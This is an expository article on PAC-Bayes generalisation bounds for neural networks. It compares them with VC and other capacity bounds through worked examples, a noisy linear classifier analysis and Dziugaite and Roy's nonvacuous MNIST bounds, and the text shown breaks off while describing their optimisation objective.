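# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks, and when they are looser than capacity bounds

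## What a generalisation bound says, and how capacity and PAC-Bayes bounds work

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how a trained classifier will perform on examples outside its training set. Capacity bounds, an older family, measure how rich the whole class of possible classifiers is, using VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s and apply to a classifier whose parameters are drawn from a probability distribution. The guarantee weakens as that distribution moves away from one the analyst fixed before seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's phrase for guarantees of this type.

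Neural networks are difficult for both capacity and PAC-Bayes bounds. They usually have more weights than training examples, and many bounds on their error then exceed 100%, which makes them uninformative. Some of the tightest guarantees for networks are PAC-Bayes bounds, yet PAC-Bayes bounds are also often said to be looser than capacity bounds. Both claims can be true because they refer to different bounds.

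### The learning setting

Suppose a learner has n training examples, each an input x paired with a label y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1. Classification usually uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

The population risk L(f) of a classifier f is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The empirical risk L̂(f) is its average loss on the n training examples. The learner cannot compute L(f) because the distribution is unknown. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on L(f) that consists of L̂(f) and a penalty, both of which the learner can compute.

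The simplest case is one function that the learner chose before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.012.

The probability refers only to the draw of the training sample. If many laboratories each collected their own n examples and applied the formula, at most a fraction δ of them would get a false inequality in the long run. The formula guarantees nothing about any single prediction. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that L(f) is fixed and L̂(f) is random, so the inequality limits how far the empirical risk can fall below the true risk. A misleading sample is still possible, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. The guarantee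 also no longer holds if new examples come from a different source. Seldin's example is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter.

Training breaks the condition that the learner chose f in advance. Seldin illustrates the problem with a class that is far too rich. The task is to predict from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n of them, and the class includes every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to student numbers. Some function in the class fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions are no better than guesses for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total. Its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is at least 1/4.

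The standard repair is a guarantee that covers every function in the class at once. Take a class of M functions and allow each one a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that any of the M inequalities fails is then at most δ, an argument known as the union bound. With probability at least 1−δ, every f in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/2n).

The bound now holds however training picked f. The penalty for choosing among M functions depends on ln M, which grows slowly with M. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a case in which someone compares 100 classifiers on 1,000 examples, and the best has an empirical risk of 0.26. At δ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.062, so with probability at least 0.95 the population risk of that classifier is at most 0.322.

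The analyst can also divide δ unequally, giving each function f the share P(f)δ, as long as the values P(f) sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the sample. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(f)), so functions with a larger share get a tighter guarantee. Seldin calls this the Occam's razor bound. Here P has the same role as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound.

### Capacity bounds

A network's weights vary continuously, so M is infinite and the formula above gives no finite bound. Capacity bounds replace ln M with another measure of the size of the class.

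**VC dimension.** Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the first answer around 1970. An infinite class can still label n given points in only finitely many ways, at most 2ⁿ if there are two labels. The VC dimension v of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear separators on d inputs it is d+1. Above v points the number of labellings stops doubling with each new point: a class of VC dimension v produces at most nᵛ + 1 labellings of n points. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the labellings of 2n points matter. In Seldin's version, with probability at least 1−δ, every f in the class satisfies

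L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √(8 ln(2((2n)ᵛ + 1)/δ)/n).

The constants are loose. A linear yes/no classifier on 28 × 28 images has a VC dimension of 785, and with 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05 the penalty is 1.11. This makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the largest possible error. The penalty drops below 1 only when the VC dimension is about 640 or less. Sharper constants exist, so the example gives only a rough idea of the scale.

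**Rademacher complexity.** Give each training input a random label, +1 or −1, by the toss of a coin, and find the function in the class that agrees best with these meaningless labels. The average of its correlation with them, over many rounds of tossing, is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class:

Rad = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ], where the σᵢ are the coin tosses.

For functions with values ±1 and the 0–1 loss, the bound is L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Rad, the empirical Rademacher complexity, is computed on the training inputs, whereas VC dimension considers the worst possible set of points. If the class can fit every labelling of the training inputs, then Rad = 1 and the bound is vacuous.

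**Covering numbers.** Choose a finite set of functions such that every function in the class has almost the same losses as some member of the set, within ε on every example. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. The finite-class bound applies to the set. Moving from f to its nearest neighbour and back costs ε each way, which gives

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ε + √((ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

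More refined versions cover the class only on the sample and combine many values of ε to bound the Rademacher complexity. For a class with W weights, the most direct cover gives a ln N(ε) that grows in proportion to W. Covers that take the size of the weight matrices into account can be much smaller.

Requiring a linear separator to keep every training point at least a distance γ away limits its capacity. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius R, such separators can label at most ⌈R²/γ²⌉ + 1 points in every possible way, however many dimensions the inputs have. In exchange, the bound uses a stricter empirical risk, which also counts training examples within the margin as errors. For a network with several output classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Scaling up all the weights can widen this margin without changing any decision, so margin bounds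 for networks divide the margin by some measure of weight size. Two common measures are the spectral norm, which is the most a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

### Why counting weights fails for large networks

The VC dimension of an ordinary network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If a network has enough weights for its VC dimension to reach n, it can label some set of n points in all 2ⁿ ways. The penalty in the VC bound above is then more than √(8 ln 2), or about 2.35, so the bound gives no information about a loss that lies between 0 and 1.

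A computer stores weights at finite precision, so the class is strictly speaking finite, but this does not help. With 32 bits per weight, ln M is about 22 nats per weight (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the finite-class penalty falls below 1 only with more than eleven examples per weight.

Alquier works through a network with even simpler weights, each either +1 or −1. Its inputs are greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels and it has 100 hidden units, for a total of 1,000,100 weights. With 10,000 examples and a perfect fit to the training data, the formula bounds the population risk at about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from the formula.) A million examples would lower the bound to 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 risk of guessing at random between the two classes.

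Better constants would not solve the problem. Seldin proves that if a class can label 2n points in every possible way, there are data distributions for which the largest gap between population and empirical risk over the class averages at least 1/4. A guarantee that covers the whole class and every distribution must allow for those cases. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* attributes the looseness of VC bounds in practice to worst-case assumptions of this kind about both the function to be learned and the inputs.

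Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) similarly argue in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that a guarantee for a whole class can be too restrictive, because a complex class may still contain functions that generalise well. A bound for large networks has to depend on which function training found. Norm-based margin bounds do this to some extent by sorting functions into smaller classes according to their norms. PAC-Bayes bounds have this dependence by construction.

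### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two probability distributions over functions, or over the weights that define them. The prior P can be any distribution that the analyst fixes without looking at the data used in the bound. The posterior Q can be any distribution, and the learner may choose it after seeing that data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the requirements are much weaker, because P need not express anybody's belief and Q need not come from Bayes' rule. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

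A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a stochastic network, which draws fresh weights from the distribution Q for each prediction. The network's population risk L(Q) is the average of L(f) over functions f drawn from Q, and its empirical risk L̂(Q) is the same average of L̂(f).

The penalty depends on the KL divergence from P to Q,

KL(Q||P) = the average, over f from Q, of ln(Q(f)/P(f)),

in nats. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q moves away from P or narrows relative to it. The theorem also uses a small "kl", which is the same quantity for two biased coins with probabilities q and p:

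kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The theorem is as follows. For any prior P and any n of at least 8, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

To get a number out of it, one computes the right-hand side and searches for the largest value of L(Q) that the inequality still allows. There is no closed formula for this value, but a computer finds it quickly by repeated halving. A looser version is easier to read. Since kl(q||p) is at least 2(p−q)², the theorem implies

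L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))/2n).

This bound has the same structure as the finite-class bound, with KL(Q||P) in place of ln M. The kl form is never looser than the square-root form, and when the empirical risk is close to zero, its penalty shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Seldin compares a VC bound to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and a PAC-Bayes bound to one where they pay at the exit for what they took. The VC dimension is a property of the whole class, so it is the same whatever function training returns. A PAC-Bayes bound instead depends on the KL divergence between Q and P. If training leaves Q equal to P, the divergence is zero and the bound is close to the one for a single function fixed in advance.

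Because the theorem holds for every Q at once, the learner may search for the Q that gives the best bound. For a linear trade-off between empirical risk and KL divergence, the best Q is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each function by e^(−λnL̂(f)), where λ sets the trade-off, and rescales so that the total is 1. For a neural network, the rescaling factor is an integral over all possible settings of the network's weights, which nobody can compute. Researchers therefore usually restrict Q to a simple family such as Gaussian distributions, which makes the bound somewhat larger.

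### Where the theorem comes from, step by step

The proof is short. It replaces the union bound with an inequality that works for infinite classes.

1. **Change of measure.** For any function g and any two distributions P and Q, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(average of e^g under P). To see this, write g as ln(Q/P) + ln(e^g · P/Q). The first part averages to KL(Q||P) under Q. For the second part, Jensen's inequality allows one to move the average inside the logarithm, where the factor Q cancels. Nothing in this step is random.

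2. **Exponential moment.** Set g(f) = n · kl(L̂(f)||L(f)), which measures how badly the sample misrepresents f. For a single fixed f, the expected value of e^g over random samples is at most 2√n. P does not depend on the sample, so one may average over functions and over samples in either order. It follows that the average of e^g under P also has an expected value of at most 2√n.

3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, then, the average of e^g under P is at most 2√n/δ.

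4. **Convexity.** The function kl is convex, so n · kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) is at most the average of g under Q. Steps 1 and 3 limit that average to KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ). Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Chance enters only in the third step, through a single number that does not depend on Q, so the learner can choose Q freely afterwards. The prior must not depend on the data, because otherwise the change of order in the second step would be invalid.

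The factor 2√n comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. Earlier versions had ln(2n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), and divided by n−1. The change tightens the bound only slightly, but with 10,000 examples it lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also shows that for the 0–1 loss the expected value in the second step is at least √n, so a proof along these lines cannot remove the term. The term hardly matters for networks, because with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is about 9 nats, while KL divergences for networks commonly run into the thousands.

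The finite-class bound is a special case, up to that term. If P is uniform on M functions and Q puts all its mass on one of them, then KL(Q||P) = ln(1/(1/M)) = ln M. If Q is instead spread evenly over K functions that fit the data equally well, the divergence falls to ln(M/K). With a million functions, of which a thousand fit equally well, it drops from 13.8 nats to 6.9, which tightens the bound because the empirical risk does not change. Seldin describes spreading Q in this way as avoiding selection when it is not necessary.

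### Noise on the weights, and why it is needed

For networks the usual choice is to add Gaussian noise to the weights. Let w be the vector of trained weights, and let w₀ be a vector fixed in advance, for example the random starting point of training. Take Q = N(w, σ²I), which adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each trained weight, and P = N(w₀, σ²I), which does the same around w₀. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point u is (|u−w₀|² − |u−w|²)/2σ². Under Q the first square averages |w−w₀|² + Wσ², for a network with W weights, and the second averages Wσ². The noise terms cancel, and

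KL(Q||P) = |w−w₀|²/2σ².

More noise thus lowers the penalty. For example, if training on 60,000 examples moved the weights a distance of 10 from w₀, then with δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1 the divergence is 5,000 nats and the penalty in the square-root form is 0.20. Reducing σ to 0.05 raises these to 20,000 nats and 0.41. At σ = 0.01 the divergence is 500,000 nats and the penalty is 2.04, so the bound is vacuous. But noise also disturbs the network's predictions, so a larger σ tends to raise the empirical risk L̂(Q). The bound is tightest at an intermediate σ, and its value there depends on how much noise the network can tolerate before it starts making mistakes on the training data.

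The number of weights does not appear in this formula, except through the distance |w−w₀|. It comes back as soon as Q is narrower than P. If the posterior has standard deviation s and the prior σ, the divergence is

KL(Q||P) = |w−w₀|²/2σ² + (W/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

A posterior ten times narrower than the prior adds 1.8 nats per weight to the KL term, so the bound grows with the number of weights, like capacity bounds based on weight counts. For a network with a million weights trained on 60,000 examples, this alone makes the bound vacuous.

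The same formula shows why a standard PAC-Bayes bound needs randomness. Without noise, s is zero and the logarithm is infinite. More generally, a continuous prior gives probability zero to any single weight vector, so the KL divergence for a single vector is infinite and the bound gives no information. Rounding the weights to 32 bits and using a uniform prior over the rounded values makes the divergence finite, but it is then 22 nats per weight, the same as for the finite class. A useful bound for an ordinary trained network therefore needs either added noise or a much shorter description of the weights.

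The noise also changes what the guarantee covers. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, a standard PAC-Bayes bound holds for the average over Q, and with high probability only over the training sample. It does not cover one particular draw of the weights, though some variants do, and Alquier proves one. Neither type directly covers the deterministic network, the single set of trained weights that people use. Passing from the stochastic network to the deterministic one is called derandomisation, and it usually weakens the guarantee.

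### Origins

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first PAC guarantee for a Bayesian method. David MacKay had suggested that a model under which the data are more probable, in the Bayesian sense, should also generalise better. According to Shawe-Taylor's lecture slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the 1997 paper made the first formal link between this probability and generalisation. Its bound used the volume of a sphere inside the set of classifiers that agree with the training data, and it still depended on the number of dimensions. David McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian theorems* (1998) covered finite or countable classes, and in 1999 McAllester extended the result to arbitrary classes, with a penalty of √((KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n−1)). John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the kl form in a 2001 Carnegie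 Mellon technical report. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace the idea behind these bounds back to the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest encoding of the data.

### Three different comparisons

Whether a PAC-Bayes bound is "loose" depends on what one compares it with.

Capacity bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds both use the training data, but a capacity bound covers the deterministic network, while a standard PAC-Bayes bound covers a noisy version of it, which may have a higher error. A fair comparison has to account for this difference.

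A test-set bound is a confidence interval computed from examples held out of training. Because the network was not fitted to these examples, the bound for a single fixed function applies, and 10,000 of them give a penalty of about 0.012 for a network of any size. The held-out examples cannot be used for training, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound can use all of the data both to train the network and to compute the bound. Whether the extra training data makes up for the larger PAC-Bayes penalty is a practical question.

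Comparing a bound with the true error shows how loose the bound is. The true error is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the error on held-out test examples. A bound can easily do well in one comparison and badly in another. For a network with an error of 2%, a bound of 20% may be far better than any capacity bound, but it is still ten times the true error, and a test set of 1,000 examples would give a bound of about 6%.

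## A noisy linear classifier: how much randomness to allow

For a linear classifier, the noisy version's empirical risk and KL divergence both have exact formulas, so we can compute directly how the amount of noise affects a PAC-Bayes bound. Langford and Shawe-Taylor showed in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* that every linear classifier with a large margin has a noisy counterpart with a good guarantee. The slightly simpler construction below follows Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005).

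### The two terms of the bound

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w·x. Only the direction of w affects the prediction, so let |w| = 1. The normalised margin of an example is

g = y(w·x)/|x|.

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Its size depends only on the angle between x and the decision boundary. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees.

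The prior is P = N(0, I) and the posterior is Q = N(μw, I), with μ > 0. For each prediction, the noisy classifier draws a weight vector v = μw + z, where the coordinates of z are independent standard normal variables. Multiplying v by a positive constant changes no prediction, so only the size of μ relative to the noise matters, and a large μ means relatively little noise.

P and Q are Gaussians with the same spread, so the KL divergence formula from the previous section, |w−w₀|²/2σ², applies. Their centres are a distance μ apart and σ = 1, so KL(Q||P) = μ²/2.

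**The probability of an error.** A draw v gets the example (x, y) wrong when y(v·x) is negative. Dividing by |x| gives

y(v·x)/|x| = μg + y(z·x)/|x|.

The last term is, up to sign, the component of z along x, so it is a standard normal variable. The drawn classifier misclassifies the example when this variable falls below −μg, which happens with probability Φ(−μg), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The empirical risk L̂(Q) is the average of Φ(−μg) over the training examples.

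Putting both terms into the kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, with probability at least 1−δ, for all w and all μ at once,

kl(average of Φ(−μg) || L(Q)) ≤ (μ²/2 + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The dimension d does not appear, because a prediction depends only on the component of the noise vector z along x, and the typical size of that component is 1 in any number of dimensions. The total length of z is about √d, which is 28 for 784 input dimensions, so at μ = 27 the noise is longer than the signal, but most of it does not affect the prediction. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) later extended this kind of margin argument to networks with many layers.

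### Choosing the noise level

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with a margin of exactly 0.1, and δ = 0.05. The table gives the bound on the noisy classifier's population risk for several values of μ.

| μ | Empirical risk of the noisy classifier | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on its population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.309 | 12.5 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 50 | 0.201 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 200 | 0.067 |
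| 27 | 0.0035 | 364.5 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 800 | 0.078 |
| 60 | below 0.00001 | 1,800 | 0.165 |

At μ = 10 the noise is large relative to the weights. The penalty adds only about 0.04, but the noisy classifier gets 16% of the training examples wrong. At μ = 40 it makes almost no mistakes on the training data, and nearly all of the bound comes from the KL divergence. The bound is smallest near μ = 27, where the noisy classifier gets about one training example in 300 wrong. Removing those errors would increase the KL term by more than it reduced the empirical risk.

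The learner may choose the μ that minimises this curve after seeing the data, because the theorem holds for every posterior simultaneously. In Langford's experience, the curve for a classifier trained on ordinary data has a single minimum, and a search over values from 1 to 100 finds it quickly.

A rule of thumb from Langford and Shawe-Taylor gives nearly the same answer. If every example has a margin of at least γ, setting μ = 3/γ makes every margin at least three standard deviations of the noise. Errors from the noise are then rare, and the bound is roughly 9/(2γ²n). For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 this is 0.045. They used a slightly different posterior, which allows only draws whose component along w is at least μ, but its KL divergence is almost the same.

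The bound is sensitive to the margin. Halving every margin to 0.05 raises the lowest bound from 0.049 to 0.135, reached at μ of about 44. With margins of 0.01, no choice of μ brings the bound below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

The same trade-off appears in the support vector machine, a widely used algorithm that looks for a linear separator with a large margin. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, write the scaled weight vector μw as a single vector u, so that the KL divergence is |u|²/2. Minimising a weighted sum of the empirical risk and this divergence is then almost the same problem as training a support vector machine, which has the same term |u|²/2 and differs only in the loss it applies to each example.

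### From the noisy classifier back to the original one

All these figures are for a classifier that draws new weights for every prediction. We can get a guarantee for the original classifier w through the majority vote of the noisy classifiers, which predicts the label that more than half of the draws would give.

For an input x, the score v·x is normally distributed around μ(w·x). A normal distribution has more than half of its mass on the same side of zero as its centre, so the majority vote agrees with the sign of w·x and is exactly the noiseless classifier. Germain and colleagues point out that this holds for any posterior that is symmetric about w.

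The error of a majority vote is at most twice the average error of its voters. Suppose the vote is wrong on an example. Then at least half of the draws are wrong on it, so the noisy classifier errs there with probability at least 1/2. Averaging over all examples gives L(Q) ≥ L(w)/2, and therefore

L(w) ≤ 2L(Q).

In the example above, the population risk of the noiseless classifier is at most 2 × 0.049, or about 0.098.

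The doubling is often pessimistic. In this example, the noisy classifier makes more mistakes on the training data than the noiseless one, which makes none. But no smaller factor holds in general. Jin and Wang, in *Dimensionality Dependent PAC-Bayes Margin Bound*, give the limiting case, in which all new examples have a margin of zero. If they lie just on the wrong side of the boundary, the noiseless classifier is always wrong, while the noisy one is wrong only about half the time.

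A stricter error test can tighten the bound slightly when margins are large. Jin and Wang fix a threshold θ in advance and also count a draw as an error when its score y(v·x)/|x| is positive but no greater than θ. Whenever the noiseless classifier is wrong, a draw fails this test with probability at least Φ(θ), so the factor of two becomes 1/Φ(θ). In the example, θ = 0.5 lowers the bound only from 0.098 to 0.092. Langford and Shawe-Taylor also prove a bound without this factor, but it in effect halves the margin. That bound is about 0.15 in the example and is more useful when the training error is large.

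### Comparison with capacity bounds

The VC dimension of linear classifiers through the origin is d, the number of input dimensions. A VC bound for them that Jin and Wang use is

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √((d(1 + ln(2n/d)) + ln(4/δ))/n).

Its constants are better than those of the VC bound in the previous section, which would give 0.29 for ten dimensions instead of 0.095. Another standard VC bound, (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)), applies to classifiers that make no training errors. It is the fairer comparison here because it shrinks like 1/n, as the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound does when the empirical risk is near zero.

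The table compares these with two PAC-Bayes bounds, already doubled so that every figure applies to the noiseless classifier. As before, all figures assume 10,000 examples, margins of 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Input dimensions | VC bound | VC bound for zero training errors | PAC-Bayes, dimension-free | PAC-Bayes, dimension-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.183 | 0.098 | 0.030 |
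| 1,000 | 0.632 | vacuous | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.098 | 0.095 |

The first VC bound becomes vacuous at about 3,700 dimensions and the second at about 830, while the dimension-free PAC-Bayes bound stays at 0.098. It would stay there even for a support vector machine with a kernel, a function that lets the algorithm work in a feature space of very high or infinite dimension without computing the features. Langford shows that the margins, and therefore the bound, can be computed from the kernel alone.

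The ranking reverses in low dimensions. With ten input dimensions, both VC bounds are tighter than the dimension-free PAC-Bayes bound, and the VC bound for zero training errors remains tighter up to about 47 dimensions. Small margins also reverse the ranking. If the margins in the example were 0.01, the VC bounds would not change, but the dimension-free PAC-Bayes bound on the noiseless classifier would be vacuous. A large training error favours the VC bound too, because the factor of two in the PAC-Bayes bound doubles the empirical risk as well as the penalty. If 20% of the training examples were misclassified in ten dimensions, the first VC bound would be about 0.295, while any doubled PAC-Bayes bound based on a noisy empirical risk of 20% would exceed 0.4.

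Much of this weakness comes from the particular choice of posterior. Jin and Wang prove that for the same noisy classifier the term μ²/2 can be replaced by

(d/2) ln(1 + μ²/d).

One way to see this is to shrink the posterior. For any a > 0, N(aμw, a²I) makes the same predictions as N(μw, I), because scaling the weights does not change the sign of the score. Its divergence from the fixed prior N(0, I) is a²μ²/2 + (d/2)(a² − 1 − ln a²), and the best choice, a² = d/(d+μ²), gives the expression above. This is always smaller than μ²/2 and approaches it as d grows. For a fixed d it grows only logarithmically in μ, so the learner can use much less noise. In ten dimensions the best μ rises from 27 to about 44, and the bound on the noiseless classifier falls to 0.007, well below both VC bounds. With margins of 0.01 it would still be about 0.012.

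Some capacity bounds also use margins and do not depend on the dimension. The usual Rademacher bound for linear classifiers has a penalty of 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), if the analyst fixes the margin γ beforehand and scales the inputs to length 1. In the example this penalty is 0.21, a little over twice the dimension-free PAC-Bayes bound. Langford and Shawe-Taylor compared their result with earlier margin bounds for linear classifiers and found that it needed fewer examples by a factor of (ln n)² and had smaller constants (9 or 18, compared with 1,000 in one earlier bound).

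### Bounds on real data

Real training sets contain examples with small and negative margins, so the bounds are looser than in the example. Langford trained support vector machines on eight classification problems with 145 to 1,428 examples each. Langford computed the PAC-Bayes margin bound for the noisy classifier on 70% of the data and a test-set bound for the trained classifier on the remaining 30%. The PAC-Bayes bound was small enough to be informative, but the test-set bound was tighter, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all of the data.

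Germain and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 19 data sets by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound. On 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, the bound on the noisy classifier's error was 0.191, which doubles to 0.382 for the noiseless one. On held-out images, the noisy classifier had an error of 0.052 and the noiseless one 0.015. Removing the noise reduced the test error on all 19 data sets, so the factor of two was not needed in practice on any of them.

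The classifier with the tightest bound was not always the most accurate. On a mushroom data set with 4,062 training examples, the classifier trained to minimise the bound had a bound of 0.130 and a test error of 0.046. AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, had a looser bound of 0.200 but made no test errors. Minimising the bound favours weights that tolerate noise, which here reduced accuracy.

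Jin and Wang compared their dimension-dependent bound with the dimension-free one and the first VC bound above, using support vector machines on 12 data sets. They doubled the PAC-Bayes figures for the comparison. On the eight data sets with more than 2,000 examples, the dimension-dependent bound was clearly the tightest. On the four with fewer than 1,000 examples, it was still tighter than the dimension-free bound, but by a smaller margin, and the VC bound often exceeded 1. They concluded that none of the three bounds seemed useful in practice on data sets that small.

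## Networks for handwritten digits with noise fitted to each weight

For a linear classifier, one noise level is enough, and both terms of the PAC-Bayes bound have exact formulas. A network with hidden layers has no such formulas, and some of its weights tolerate far more noise than others. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) therefore gave each weight its own noise level and numerically optimised the weights and noise levels together to make the bound as small as possible. For networks with up to 2.4 million weights, trained on 55,000 images, the bounds were between 16% and 22%. As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, nobody had previously computed an informative bound for a trained network with more weights than training examples.

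### Two forerunners

The idea of giving each weight its own noise is older than PAC-Bayes theory. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, started from the principle of minimum description length. In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors on the training cases, so that the receiver can reconstruct every output. The best network is the one with the shortest total message.

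Precise weights make the message long, so the method gives each weight a Gaussian distribution Q with its own mean and variance. Sending such a noisy weight takes KL(Q||P) nats on average, where P is a distribution that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value w from Q and encodes it using P, which takes −ln P(w) nats plus a constant for the rounding. Once the receiver has all the outputs, they can rerun the training algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver recovers these bits, their length, −ln Q(w) nats plus the same constant, is subtracted from the total. The average difference is the KL divergence, the same penalty that later appeared in PAC-Bayes bounds.

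Hinton and van Camp used the method to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. The network's squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the mean. The same network without noise or penalty scored 0.967, and ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, scored 0.317. But the shortest message came from a useless network that predicted the mean for every molecule, and they avoided it only by phasing the penalty in gradually. They computed no generalisation bound. Their P was also a mixture of Gaussians fitted along with the weights, which the PAC-Bayes theorem does not allow without an extra term in the bound.

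Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed a bound for networks with two hidden units. After training, they measured the sensitivity of each weight by finding the noise variance on that weight alone that raised the training error by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Noise on all the weights together raises the error more than noise on any one of them, so they shrank the variances by a common factor until the whole noisy network met the same target. Their prior was a Gaussian centred at zero. They chose its width from a list of candidates and used a union bound to account for that choice.

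The experiments used two small problems. One was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which carried information about the label. The other used 200 examples from the public data set ADULT. The comparison was a margin bound for the deterministic network, based on the size of the weights in each layer. That bound was around 100 or more, on a scale where 1 means always wrong. Penalties of this type usually shrink like 1/√n, so the margin bound would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much data to become informative. The bound on the noisy network was two to three orders of magnitude lower and was not vacuous.

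The size of this gap is approximate because the margin bound contains an unknown constant, for which Langford and Caruana used an educated guess. The two bounds also cover different classifiers, although the noise raised the true error on ADULT by only about half a percentage point. The PAC-Bayes bound was less useful for deciding when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, whereas the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT.

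The sensitivity analysis does not work for large networks. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing any single weight usually has almost no effect on the training error, so testing them one by one reveals little about which ones matter.

### Descending the bound

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the sensitivity analysis with gradient descent on the bound itself. They used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They grouped the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They first trained each network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent until it made almost no errors on the training images.

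They then built a noisy version of the trained network. The posterior Q gives weight i an independent Gaussian distribution with mean wᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. The prior P gives every weight the same standard deviation σ and centres weight i at w₀ᵢ, its random value before training. The divergence is a sum with one term per weight:

KL(Q||P) = ½ Σ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/σ² + sᵢ²/σ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ²/σ²) ].

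A weight adds nothing to this sum if it stays at its starting value and the network still works when the weight's noise is as wide as the prior's. The network can therefore have a very large number of unimportant weights while the sum barely grows. A weight adds a lot if it must be precise or has moved far from its starting value.

Earlier work centred the prior at zero. Centring it at the random starting weights is equally valid, because they do not depend on the data, and gave much better bounds. In the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, for example, the squares of the starting weights sum to about 580. If the prior were centred at zero with variance e⁻⁶, the value from which the optimisation started, the KL divergence in the bound would be roughly 118,000 nats even for an untrained network. If the prior were centred at the starting weights, it would be zero.

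**The objective.** The quantity to minimise was

(average logistic loss of the noisy network) + √((KL(Q||P) + log terms)/(2(n−1))),

where the log terms cover the confidence level and the choice of σ. This differs from the final bound in two ways, both of which give gradient descent a usable slope. The logistic loss replaces the 0–1 loss, which does not change under small changes to the weights. They scaled it so that it is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. The square-root form replaces the kl form, which is almost flat while the bound is close to 1.

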